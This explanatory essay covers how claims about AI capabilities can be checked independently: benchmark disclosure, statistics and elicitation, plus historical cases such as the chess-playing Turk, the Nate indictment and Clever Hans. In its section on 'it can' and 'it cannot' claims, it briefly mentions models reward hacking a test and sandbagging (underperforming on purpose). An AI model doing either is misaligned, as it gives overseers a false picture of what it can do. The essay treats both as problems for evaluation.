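# How capability claims about AI systems can be independently verified

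## What a capability claim says and what it takes to check one

A capability claim is a statement that a given system can do a given task under given conditions. Examples are "this program plays chess at grandmaster strength" and "this model finds security flaws in unfamiliar code". People made such claims about machines long before computers, and audiences have usually found them hard to check because the maker owns the machine, chooses when to show it and knows things about it that nobody else does.

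Most capability claims about today's AI models are test scores. A developer runs a new model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and publishes the percentage solved. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how these scores, once published in peer-reviewed papers, now reach the public mainly through press releases and company blogs. Customers, investors and regulators act on the scores, but few of them could rerun the test. An independent check requires someone other than the claimant to establish whether the claim is true. The first obstacle is often that the claim is too vague to be true or false.

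### What one sentence leaves open

Checking the claim "model X solves 25% of benchmark Y" starts with identifying X. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) notes that developers sometimes swap the model behind an unchanged name, so two papers written six months apart may report on different systems under the same name. For a model that anyone can download, the company hosting it also matters. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, describes hosts that cut answers short or returned nothing.

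Interpreting the score also requires details about the test, Y. If each question has four options, blind guessing would score 25% on average. The developer may also have left some questions out. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test built from real software bugs. Leaving out 23 problems can change a score by at most 4.6 points, but readers can calculate that limit only if they know about the omission.

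A model's score also depends on the software and budget it was given. A harness (many papers say "scaffold") is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and retries during a task. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Evaluators count the budget in tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The name of a benchmark doesn't reveal how much a larger budget will change the score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports the effect of raising the limit on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from one million tokens per attempt to ten million. The share solved rose by an average of 11.7 points across six models, but the exact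 size of that figure means little because it rests on twelve problems and the models differed widely. On HealthBench, a medical test, a far larger budget added 0.3 points.

The answers also need to be graded. A short program can check a numerical answer, but evaluators often use a second language model to grade answers to open-ended questions. Epoch AI warns that the choice of this model can affect the score considerably.

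Finally, someone who reads "25% on Y" can't tell whether Y was the only benchmark the developer ran or the most flattering of thirty. Baack and colleagues collected the 231 benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The count excludes the longer technical documents, and a developer can have good reasons for choosing an unusual test.

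Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their study after finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still could not tell which figure to cite. They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each disclosed its testing conditions. The eight papers on agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) averaged 0.38, and none disclosed what its runs cost. One person did the scoring in a single pass, so the exact averages deserve little weight, but anyone can easily confirm that the cost figures are missing.

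When Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, with its independent runs, most matched closely. This suggests that the usual problem with a published score is missing detail rather than dishonesty. The result carries over only weakly to agents and their harnesses, because GPQA is a very simple benchmark with few settings to choose. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says that a capability claim without its testing conditions is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

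A checkable version of the claim might read: "The March release of model X, accessed through its developer's interface, solved 75 of the 300 questions in version 2 of benchmark Y. It had one attempt per question, a Python tool and a limit of one million tokens. The benchmark's own code marked the answers, and the developer ran no other mathematics test." Several groups have tried to make such detail routine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to disclose prompts, tools, harness and resource limits. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds the stopping rule, the exact model file and the statistical uncertainty. But in January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

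### Two short calculations

Suppose the developer has disclosed everything, and X got 75 of 300 questions right. A different 300 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for estimating this variation. With a score s on n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). For X, that is √(0.25 × 0.75/300) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the data are consistent with a true rate of about 20% to 30%.

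If a rival model scores 30% on a test of the same length, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, which is larger than either model's own error, so the five-point lead could easily be luck. If both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference. The standard error also grows when questions come in related groups. If the 300 questions consisted of 100 passages with three questions each, and the first model always got all three right or all three wrong, there would be only 100 independent observations and the standard error of its score would be 4.3 points. Miller found that allowing for such groups roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and increased it by less on two others.

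NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 separates accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The simple formula gives the uncertainty for the wider population. The uncertainty is smaller for someone who cares only about these 300 questions, because only the model's behaviour can vary from run to run. Most people who quote a score want to say something about the skill, so the wider interval is appropriate for them.

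A model's reported success rate also depends on how many tries it gets. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it succeeds at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. An evaluator could therefore honestly report either 10% or 65%. With k tries and a chance p of success on each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Evaluators call this pass@k, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains how to estimate it from repeated runs.

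The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that averages 10% on a benchmark reaches 65% in ten tries only if it has the same one-in-ten chance of solving every problem. If it always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, it still scores 10% after ten tries. Converting between single-try and ten-try scores therefore requires the results for each problem.

There can be a very large gap between how often a model solves a task at least once and how often it solves it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for several models that each tried 507 business tasks twenty times. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the highest figure of any model, but its estimated rate of succeeding on all twenty tries was 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra solved 58.31% on a single try and scored 46.89% on the stricter all-twenty measure. The at-least-once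 rate is useful to someone who can recognise a right answer among several, for example by running a piece of code to see whether it works, but it is not much help to someone who has to trust the first reply. McFadyen and colleagues measured a similar effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Letting models resubmit answers added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they were not.

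### Demonstration, evaluation, verification, audit

These words often stand in for one another in press coverage, and a good deal of confusion follows.

In a demonstration, the person showing the system chooses the inputs, the conditions or both, as when a founder types a prepared question into a chatbot on stage. The demonstration may be honest, but the audience sees only the cases the founder picked and cannot tell how the system does on others. An evaluation is a test with tasks, conditions and scoring fixed in advance, so it can reveal failures. It does not require an outsider, and developers constantly evaluate their own models.

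Verification establishes whether a specific statement made by someone else is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification in much the same way, but uses "evaluation" more loosely, for any measurement or analysis of a system or the organisation behind it. An audit is broader still. In the paper's definition, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor examining the 25% figure might rerun the test, and might also ask whether the company had followed its own testing policy and what happened to the results it did not publish.

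Outsiders can evaluate a model without verifying the developer's claim about it. If a university group tests X with its own harness and gets 31%, the result is useful, but it neither confirms nor refutes the developer's 25%, because the conditions differ. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes between confirming a developer's tests and applying independent methods. Rerunning the original test can expose mistakes in how the developer ran it, while a test with a different design is more likely to show that the original didn't measure the claimed skill.

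### "It can" and "it cannot"

One sound success is enough to show that a system can do something, though how often it can do it is a separate claim. A model that has produced a correct proof of an open conjecture can produce one, even if its previous hundred attempts failed.

A result is sound only if the answer is right, the system did the work itself, the answer was not a lucky guess, and the system could not have copied it. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. NIST distinguishes the two cases because a question written after a model finished training cannot have been in the training data, but the model may still find the answer online during the test. The usual protection against leaks into training is a held-out test set, meaning questions that the evaluator keeps from the developer so that nobody can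 prepare the system for them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST began a programme along these lines in 2026. A model can also score well by exploiting a flaw in the test, known as reward hacking, and such a score is not evidence of the capability being tested.

A claim that a system cannot do something is much harder to check than a claim that it can. A failed attempt may mean that the system lacks the ability, or that the budget ran out, the instructions were unclear or the harness lacked a tool. The system might also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, or failed by chance. By the arithmetic above, a model with a 10% chance of success on each try fails ten times in a row 35% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

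A serious claim that a system cannot do something therefore depends on elicitation, which means evaluators' efforts to get the system's best performance. They rewrite prompts, add tools, raise budgets and sometimes train the model further on the task. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, tells evaluators to make these adjustments on one portion of the questions and report results on another. Otherwise they may tune the setup to the test and overstate what the model can do.

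*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) measures elicitation against what a motivated bad actor would do. It concedes that there is always some further way to improve performance, and it leaves open how much elicitation is enough. For example, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on 71 hacking puzzles were still improving when the budget ran out at 50 million tokens.

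*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and argues that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on capability, because later training, better tools or a new way of interacting with the model may turn failure into success. This is right as a point about proof, but negative results can still be useful evidence. If skilled people with large budgets and several harnesses fail to get a result, and fail again after training the model on the task, that is some reason to think other people will fail in the near future. The same paper allows that, for misuse, only what humans can elicit matters. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a developer might argue for inability in a form that others can challenge, by recording the elicitation effort, keeping transcripts of individual runs, and submitting both to independent review. Even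 then, the evidence supports only the conclusion that these people, with these methods and this much effort, had not got the system to do the task by that date.

### Four questions for any claim

Whatever the machine and whatever the century, an outsider can ask the same four things about a capability claim.

Checking a capability claim depends partly on how much access outsiders have to the system, its internals, its records and its makers. Without that access, the people demonstrating a system can hide the real cause of its performance or the conditions that made it possible. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products, which seldom reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened or withheld bad results.

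Replication means that people other than those who first reported a result obtain it again. It guards against flukes, bugs and adjustments that the original team did not report. It also requires a lot from the claimant. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a faithful rerun may need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubrics, and that outsiders often struggle to get either.

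A log is a record, made during a run, of what the system received, did and produced. Without one, people who later disagree about what happened have only memory and reputation to rely on. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep complete logs of the model's work and of any model that graded it, and to record the version, the provider and all settings, because logs without those details may be impossible to interpret later.

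Checking a capability claim also means asking whether anyone competent has tried to prove it wrong. Such adversarial scrutiny protects against friendly testing, in which everyone involved looks for cases where the system does well. It is broader than what the AI industry usually calls "adversarial testing", which is trying to get round a model's safeguards. It also includes the work of a chess master who suspects a hidden player, or a statistician who reruns an analysis hoping the effect will vanish.

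## The chess-playing Turk and later machines with hidden operators

In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official serving Empress Maria Theresa, showed the court in Vienna a machine that appeared to play chess but was operated by a strong player hidden inside. The machine, known as the Turk, had a carved figure in Turkish dress seated behind a wooden cabinet with a chessboard on top. The figure moved the pieces with its left hand, rolled its eyes, put back pieces that opponents had moved illegally, and usually won. After Kempelen died in 1804, his son sold the machine to Johann Nepomuk Maelzel, a Bavarian musician and builder of automata, who toured Europe with it and took it to the United States in 1826.

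Neither Kempelen nor Maelzel quite claimed that the Turk was a pure machine. Kempelen called it a "bagatelle" whose effect came from illusion, and when people asked Maelzel whether it was a pure machine, he answered, "I will say nothing about it." Both men instead implied it through the performance, which began with an inspection of the cabinet.

### The inspection and the man inside

Robert Willis's *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player of Mr. De Kempelen* (1821) gives the best record of Maelzel's routine. Maelzel first unlocked a small cupboard on one side of the chest. The cupboard seemed full of machinery, and he opened its back door and held a lighted candle there so that the audience saw light through the wheels. He then took the candle away and locked the back door. Next he pulled out a long drawer at the bottom and removed the chessmen and a cushion. He opened the large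 cupboard only after that, front and back, and held up the candle again to show a few scattered pieces of machinery. He turned the chest round, lifted the figure's robes and opened two small doors in its body. Finally he shut everything, busied himself at the back for a while, took a pipe from the figure's hand and wound a key, and the game began.

John Kearsley Mitchell, a Philadelphia physician, bought the Turk with a group of friends and had it working again in 1840. His son published his description of the interior in 1857, in *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player*. According to him, the operator sat on a low seat with greased runners, which slid along iron rails behind the drawer. The drawer looked as deep as the chest, but its back was a moving panel that stopped about a foot and a half in, leaving a hidden channel a little over a foot wide where the operator could stretch out his legs.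 The wheels in the small cupboard were thin brass dummies, with room for his body behind them.

Mitchell seems to have got the order of the operator's movements wrong. Evans (1939), in *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton*, prints a correction by George Allen, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who compared the surviving eyewitness accounts. In Allen's version, the operator began in the large compartment, with its doors closed, while the audience looked through the small one. Maelzel then locked the small compartment's back door, walked slowly round to the front and pulled out the drawer, which gave the operator time to slide across behind the dummy wheels and close a thin partition after him. The large compartment was now empty, so Maelzel could show it from both sides and leave its front doors swinging while he turned the chest.

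With the doors shut, the operator folded the interior fittings against the walls and had the whole chest to work in. He couldn't see the board above him, so he followed the game by watching 64 small iron discs, one hanging under each numbered square. The opponent's chessmen contained magnets. When someone lifted a piece, the disc beneath it dropped and swung for several seconds, and when they put it down on another square, the disc under that square jumped up. The operator copied the move onto a small pegboard and decided on a reply. He placed the point of a pantograph, a jointed linkage that reproduces a movement at a distance, on the matching square of the pegboard. The Turk's arm moved to the same square above, and he twisted the pantograph's handle to open or close its fingers. Other wheels only made a noise like clockwork.

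The hidden operator also needed a flame for light, and it made smoke. William Kummer, who operated the machine for Mitchell, explained in 1859 that tubes carried the smoke out through the turban, where the candles around the chessboard disguised it.

### Why the open doors were convincing

A spectator who had watched the whole routine could truthfully say that Maelzel had shown every compartment and that no man was in it. Most people concluded from this that no man was in the chest, but opening compartments one after another only rules out something that stays put, such as a brick. A person can move between compartments as they are opened and closed. To rule out a person, the audience needed to see all the compartments empty at the same moment, and Willis reckoned that nearly half the chest was out of sight when spectators believed they had seen everything.

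The candle test could detect a person behind the machinery, because a body would have blocked the light, but Maelzel performed it when the operator was elsewhere in the cabinet. He controlled the order in which the doors were opened and the time between them, so the inspection was a demonstration rather than an evaluation, however many doors he opened. A visitor who could have asked him to reopen the first door would have learned more from that one request than from the entire routine.

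Closer inspection didn't necessarily reveal the operator. During the machine's last public season in Philadelphia, Mitchell let the pupils of a girls' school crowd round the cabinet and look and touch as they pleased, while he opened one door after another and held up the candle. None of them found the young man inside, who was watching them through gaps in the partition. They had far better access than Maelzel's audiences, but Mitchell still chose the order in which he opened the doors.

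Friendly witnesses made the machine harder to assess. Karl Gottlieb von Windisch, who wrote a book of letters about it in Kempelen's time, assured readers that Kempelen kept all the doors open together rather than shutting one as he opened another. Willis checked this against Kempelen's own engraving, published with the letters, which shows two of the back doors closed.

The exhibitor's reputation also affected how people judged the machine. Robert Gilmor, a Baltimore merchant whose diary Evans quotes, saw the Turk in May 1827 and rejected the idea of a hidden man because it would be "a contemptible trick". Maelzel also exhibited a mechanical trumpeter and rope-dancers that were genuine machines, and Gilmor reasoned that someone who could build those would not resort to fraud. He concluded that Maelzel was playing the game himself through concealed keys, and changed his mind only later.

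The chess was also less impressive than it looked. Mitchell reports that Maelzel agreed to full games only when he was sure of winning. Otherwise the Turk played endgames from a book of seventeen positions in which the first move decided the game, and the Turk always moved first. The operator had a copy of the book inside the chest.

### Willis's measurements

Willis set out to show that a grown man could fit inside the machine. He described the unseen space behind the drawer as 8 inches high, 14 inches wide and 3 feet 11 inches long. He drew a false back in the large cupboard that would swing up to join the compartments, and a hollow in the Turk's body with an opening 15 inches by 12. He then drew a series of plates showing an imaginary player in three positions, each matched to a step in Maelzel's routine.

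Edgar Allan Poe, who saw the machine later, and Mitchell, who owned it, both gave the length of the entire chest as 3 feet 6 inches. A space 3 feet 11 inches long wouldn't fit inside it, so the figures are uncertain. But even by Mitchell's dimensions of 3½ by 2 by 2½ feet, the chest had a volume of 17.5 cubic feet, or about half a cubic metre, roughly seven times the volume of an adult's body. The dummy machinery and the shallow-looking drawer made the chest seem too full to hold a man, but measuring it would have corrected that impression.

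Willis noticed that the key seemed to make the same number of turns at every winding, however many moves the Turk had made since the last one. The Turk once made sixty-three moves on a single winding, but on other occasions Maelzel wound it again after seven moves, or three, and once before it had made any. The winding a spring or weight needs depends on the work it has done, and a spring that was already tight would have stopped the key. Willis concluded that the key drove nothing except, perhaps, a ratchet that made the right sound. He could work this out without seeing inside the machine, by counting the moves and the turns of the key.

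He also asked why Maelzel freely displayed the machinery when it was still but hid it when it was supposed to be working. An honest inventor would have every reason to show at least some of it in motion.

Once Willis had shown that a person could be inside the machine, the inspection stopped being evidence that nobody was, whether or not he had found the actual method. The audience had believed in a machine only because they thought nobody could be inside. Willis said only that his method was feasible and that a concealed player was therefore probable. Poe later objected, correctly, that showing how a thing might be done is very far from showing that it is done that way. Willis did get some details wrong, such as having the operator put his head inside the figure and watch the board through its waistcoat. Joseph von Racknitz, in Dresden, had correctly guessed in 1789 that the machine used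 magnets, but he too put the player in the wrong place.

### Poe's observations, good and bad

Poe's essay on the machine appeared in April 1836 in the *Southern Literary Messenger*, a magazine in Richmond, Virginia. *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997) reprints it in full. Much of Poe's solution was second-hand. He had read the physicist David Brewster's summary of the earlier theory, and he repeated the mistake about the operator looking out through the figure's chest. He contributed seventeen observations of how the machine and its owner behaved, which vary greatly in quality.

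Poe's most useful observation is about William Schlumberger, who travelled everywhere with Maelzel and had no obvious job apart from helping to pack and unpack. People saw him just before and just after the chess exhibition, but never during it. When he fell ill in Richmond, the chess exhibitions stopped until he recovered, and Maelzel gave some other reason for the interruption. Poe had heard a similar story about an Italian in Kempelen's party.

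The interruption of the show during Schlumberger's illness is good evidence of a hidden operator because it links the performance to a particular person. If the Turk were clockwork, his health should make no difference to it. However, one illness is a small sample, and the show might have stopped because an indispensable assistant was in bed. The *New-York Spectator*'s *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player*, which summarised the essay that June, cited his absences as corroboration. A more direct test would have been to have Schlumberger sit in the front row while the Turk played. This would not have been foolproof, since Maelzel had already considered putting a friend in the box for an evening while Schlumberger played against the Turk in full view. Anyone running the test would have needed to account for every competent chess player in the company, without warning.

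Willis had reported that Maelzel always opened the doors in the same order. Poe noticed that he sometimes varied it, for instance by opening the drawer first, but never in a way that would have exposed a man moving inside as the theory required. Maelzel always closed the small cupboard's back door and pulled out the drawer before opening the large compartment. Variation within fixed limits is stronger evidence of a hidden operator than a rigid routine, which might just be habit.

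Another of Poe's observations is hard to reconcile with what Mitchell found. Poe claimed that if the opponent took back a move just as the Turk's shoulder began to stir, the arm would stop before Maelzel had changed anything on the Turk's own board. He inferred that someone inside could see the opponent's table. The operator could use the discs to follow only the board above his head, so either the operator heard what had happened or Poe's description is unreliable.

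Poe also relied on a bad premise. The Turk sometimes lost, and he took this as proof that it wasn't a machine, because a true machine "would always win". He thought that whoever discovered how to make a machine play one game could extend the same principle until it won every game. But a machine that plays by the rules can still play badly, as decades of losing chess programs later showed. By the same premise, if Schlumberger had never lost, Poe would have had one less reason to suspect him.

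Poe and Willis both assumed that a mechanism could not respond to the changing circumstances of a game. Poe contrasted chess with the calculating machine that Charles Babbage was designing in England, where each step follows from the data. In chess, he said, no move follows necessarily from the one before. But a machine can take the opponent's move as new data and apply a fixed rule to it. The two best-known critics of the Turk were therefore right that it had a hidden operator, but partly for a wrong reason that would have led them to dismiss a genuine chess machine without examining it.

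### Baltimore in 1827 and the disclosure of 1837

By the time Poe wrote, two boys had already seen the operator. According to Allen's account in Evans, they climbed onto the roof of a shed beside Maelzel's exhibition room in Baltimore during extremely hot weather in the last week of May 1827. After the show, Maelzel rolled the Turk behind the curtain, opened the shutters and lifted the top off the chest, and Schlumberger climbed out in his shirt-sleeves. One boy told his father, and on June 1 the *Baltimore Gazette* ran an article headed "The Chess-Player Discovered".

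The boys' story had almost no effect. The *National Intelligencer*, an influential Washington newspaper, suggested that Maelzel had planted it to keep up interest, and other papers did not pursue it. The boys had better evidence than Willis or Poe, since they had seen the operator. But they had no physical proof and could not repeat the observation, so people believed whomever they preferred to believe. In the same month, two brothers named Walker began exhibiting an imitation Turk in New York. The public still preferred Maelzel's, though a working copy should have made people more suspicious of the original.

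An insider's disclosure did more damage. Jacques Mouret, a French player who had operated the Turk for Maelzel, revealed the secret to a Paris magazine, which published it in 1834. A French chess journal printed a fuller version in 1836, and Philadelphia's *National Gazette* carried that account in February 1837. The Lost Museum Archive's *Automaton Chess Player, 1770* dates the newspaper exposure of the concealed assistant to 1837. Unlike the two boys on a roof, Mouret could explain how the machine worked, but he had sold his story, and Mitchell wanted to see for himself. Mitchell examined the machine in 1840 and found no sign that it had ever worked without someone inside. A fire destroyed the Turk in 1854, three years before Mitchell's description appeared, so when Allen disagreed with him about the doors, neither could check the machine.

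Ajeeb, an "automaton" first shown in London in 1868, concealed a series of strong players much as the Turk had. Mephisto, which the artificial-limb maker Charles Godfrey Gumpel unveiled in 1878, was harder for a sceptic to expose because its player sat in a different room and controlled the figure through electrical connections. A visitor could have taken the figure apart and found nobody. Garry Kasparov likewise suspected that people outside the machine had helped IBM's Deep Blue when it played him in 1997.

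### A chess machine that really was one

The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo completed a true chess automaton, El Ajedrecista ("the chess player"), in 1912 and showed it in Paris two years later. It played only one kind of endgame, in which it had a king and a rook and had to checkmate a human opponent who had only a king.

Electrical contacts in the board registered where the opponent's king stood. If that king was on the same side of the board as the rook, the machine moved the rook to the other side. Otherwise, if the king was more than one row away from the rook, the rook advanced a row to shrink the king's territory. When the rook could advance no further, the machine checked how far apart the two kings were and either brought its own king closer, made a waiting move with the rook, or gave check. If the opponent made an illegal move, a lamp lit, and after three such moves the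 machine stopped playing.

It won every time, because a king and rook always beat a lone king if the stronger side plays correctly. But from some positions it needed more than fifty moves, enough for a human opponent to claim a draw under tournament rules.

Torres Quevedo's claim was much smaller than the one made for the Turk, and an outsider could check nearly all of it. The rules were few enough to write on a card, and anyone with the card could put the king on any square, predict the machine's reply and see whether it came. Technical magazines described the mechanism, and engineers could examine it while it ran, which Maelzel never allowed with the Turk. The machine survives in Madrid. A hidden expert would have been pointless in a game where the correct moves follow from a short list of rules, and an expert would also have mated faster than the machine did.

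### Nate

In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud, alleging that the app, like the Turk, relied on hidden human operators, in this case workers in a call centre. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025), Saniger founded Nate in about 2018. A customer who found a pair of sneakers on any retailer's website could tap "buy" in the app, which was then supposed to choose the size, fill in the billing and delivery details, and confirm the order. Saniger told investors that artificial intelligence did this and that Nate was "able to transact online without human intervention", except in some "edge cases" where the AI failed.

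Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. *The Justice Department has indicted the former CEO of a shopping app* (Morris, 2025) reports that workers in Romania also handled orders. Saniger had acquired AI software from another firm and hired data scientists to develop it, but according to the indictment, the software never completed purchases consistently. In autumn 2021, as the holiday season approached, he allegedly had engineers write simpler bots to handle some of the orders, although he had previously said that Nate did not use bots. He raised more than $40 million from investors, based partly on his claims about the AI.

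An investor trying Nate's app had much the same evidence as a person playing the Turk. The chess game and the sneaker order were both real, but neither showed whether a machine or a person had done the work. The difference affected Nate's value to investors, because software could process a million more orders at little cost, while processing them by hand would require the company to hire more people.

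When investors asked about automation during due diligence, the checks they make before committing money, Saniger repeated the claim that it was full, according to prosecutors. Nate had a dashboard that displayed the automation rate and would have settled the question, but neither the investors nor most of the staff could see it. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told employees to keep the rate secret, calling it a trade secret.

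The Information, a technology news site, first made the practice public in 2022, when it reported on the people working behind the app. Almost three years later, prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of twenty years, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission filed a parallel civil action. At that point no court had tested the charges, and Saniger was entitled to the presumption of innocence. The details above are allegations the government had yet to prove, though they are much more specific than anything the investors had been able to establish for themselves.

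### Two films

A company can also mislead without a hidden operator, by controlling what viewers see of a system on film. In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving through city streets and parking itself. The opening text stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. In 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, then Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified under oath in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said that the car had followed a route mapped in advance, that drivers had intervened during practice runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while the team was trying to film the parking. He defended the film as meant to portray what Tesla could build into the system, not to show accurately what customers could buy in 2016, but the opening text described what the car was doing at the time.

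Google's December 2023 video introducing its Gemini model appeared to show a spoken conversation about live video, but Google's staff had given the model still images and typed prompts. In one scene, a hand made the shapes of rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini named the game at once. Staff had shown the model all three shapes together, with a hint that it was a game. In a note with the video, Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but did not mention the stills or the typing. When reporters asked, Google replied that the prompts and outputs were real, and that the video illustrated what using Gemini could look like and was meant to inspire developers. Google had also published a written account of the prompts, so readers could work out how the video differed from the real exchange within a day or so. Viewers of Tesla's video waited more than six years,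 until the testimony became public in January 2023.

### Catching a hidden operator from outside

An outsider with only a customer account could have learned a fair amount about a service like Nate, most simply by timing orders. Nobody can read a checkout page, choose a size and type an address in two seconds, so orders consistently completed that quickly would rule out manual work. Slow orders would be less conclusive, because the retailer's website or the service's software could also cause delays.

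Placing many orders at once is a more revealing test for hidden operators. If 200 people are on shift and each purchase takes one of them three minutes, they can finish about 67 orders a minute. If testers place 670 orders at once, the last will take around ten minutes, and the delay will grow in proportion to the size of the batch. Software running on rented computers can usually expand to meet a surge, so its delays should grow much less. The test has to be unannounced, because a company with notice could bring in extra staff.

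Testing at night works on the same principle, provided it is night where the workers are. Three in the morning in New York is mid-afternoon in Manila. Testers would do better to place identical orders every hour for a week or two, including public holidays in the countries where workers might be, and look for a pattern that follows work shifts.

All of these tests separate people from software, but they can't separate AI from the simple bots that Nate allegedly added in 2021. To do that, the testers could build a small online shop and order from it through the app. A script written for particular retailers would probably fail on an unfamiliar shop, but a person or the AI that Nate advertised would complete the order. The shop's records, which Nate would not control, would then help to tell the person from the AI by showing where the visitor connected from, how the cursor moved, and how long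 each field took to fill in.

The strongest evidence is in the company's records. An investor could pick 50 past orders at random and ask for the system log of each one, along with the contractors' timesheets for the same hours. If the software had completed none of the 50, the true automation rate would very likely be below 6%, since a rate of 6% or more would produce that result less than one time in twenty. A few manual orders would be consistent with Saniger's "edge cases", but 50 would not. A founder can refuse by calling the data a trade secret, and the investor can then decline to invest. Prosecutors and courts can compel a company to hand over the records, but usually only after the investors' money is gone.

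## Clever Hans and the need for blind tests

In 1904 thousands of people came to a courtyard in northern Berlin to watch a horse named Hans do arithmetic. He tapped out his answers with his right forefoot. Unlike the Turk, he had no hidden operator, and no insider had a secret to sell. His owner, the retired mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed that he had taught a horse to think. A commission looked for trickery and correctly found none. Hans still couldn't do arithmetic, because von Osten was giving him the answers without knowing it.

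### What von Osten claimed

*Clever Hans* (1911), by Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who worked out what was happening, describes the daily show. Hans could apparently add, subtract, multiply and divide, read German, tell the time, name musical notes and give the date of any day in the year. Asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. Some teachers put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Von Osten charged nothing, let visitors walk up to the horse, and explained his method to anyone who asked. He had spent four years teaching Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots.

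The case became harder to dismiss in July, when a zoologist named Schillings arrived as a sceptic and found that Hans answered him too, even with von Osten away. About forty people eventually got answers from the horse, though at first only von Osten and Schillings got them reliably. These sessions replicated the original result in a sense, but they also repeated whatever had caused it, because nearly all of the questioners knew the right answer and watched the hoof as they waited for it.

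Von Osten knew that Hans tended to fail when the questioner didn't know the answer. He attributed this to the horse sensing the person's ignorance and losing respect for them. His explanation made these failures, the most revealing evidence about Hans, look like another sign of the horse's intelligence.

### What the commission concluded

Thirteen men signed the commission's report of September 12, 1904. They included Paul Busch, a circus manager; Carl Stumpf, director of the Psychological Institute at the University of Berlin; a sensory physiologist; the director of the Berlin zoo; a vet; a schoolteacher; and two retired army officers. While von Osten questioned the horse, Busch watched von Osten's whole body, and each of the other members watched a different part of it, such as his eyes or one hand.

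The group agreed unanimously that nobody was signalling to Hans on purpose under the conditions of the test. They also ruled out "unintentional signs of the kind which are at present familiar" and recommended a serious scientific investigation. Many readers took the report to mean that Hans could think, though the group had not claimed this. Stumpf later explained that the group had acted as "a sort of court of honor" for von Osten and Schillings, whom critics had accused of deception.

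The commission had asked whether there was fraud and correctly concluded that there was none. A committee can largely settle that question by watching the people involved, considering their motives and consulting an expert on tricks. But an expert can rule out only the tricks he knows. Busch knew how circus trainers signalled to their animals, and he saw none of those signals. Stumpf suspected some sort of faint whisper because he couldn't believe that a horse would see a movement that Busch had missed.

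A more useful question would have been what, other than arithmetic, could make a horse stop tapping at the right number. An investigator can test for this without a suspect or a list of known tricks, by removing one possible cause at a time and checking whether the horse starts giving wrong answers.

The commission made one attempt at a blind test. Schillings gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten, who had been indoors, came out and asked for a sum that used it. In five trials Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the answer. This was wrong but still surprising, since von Osten didn't know the number. Pfungst thought Hans might have been responding to other people in the courtyard who had heard it, but he had too little evidence to be sure.

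### Questioners who did not know the answer

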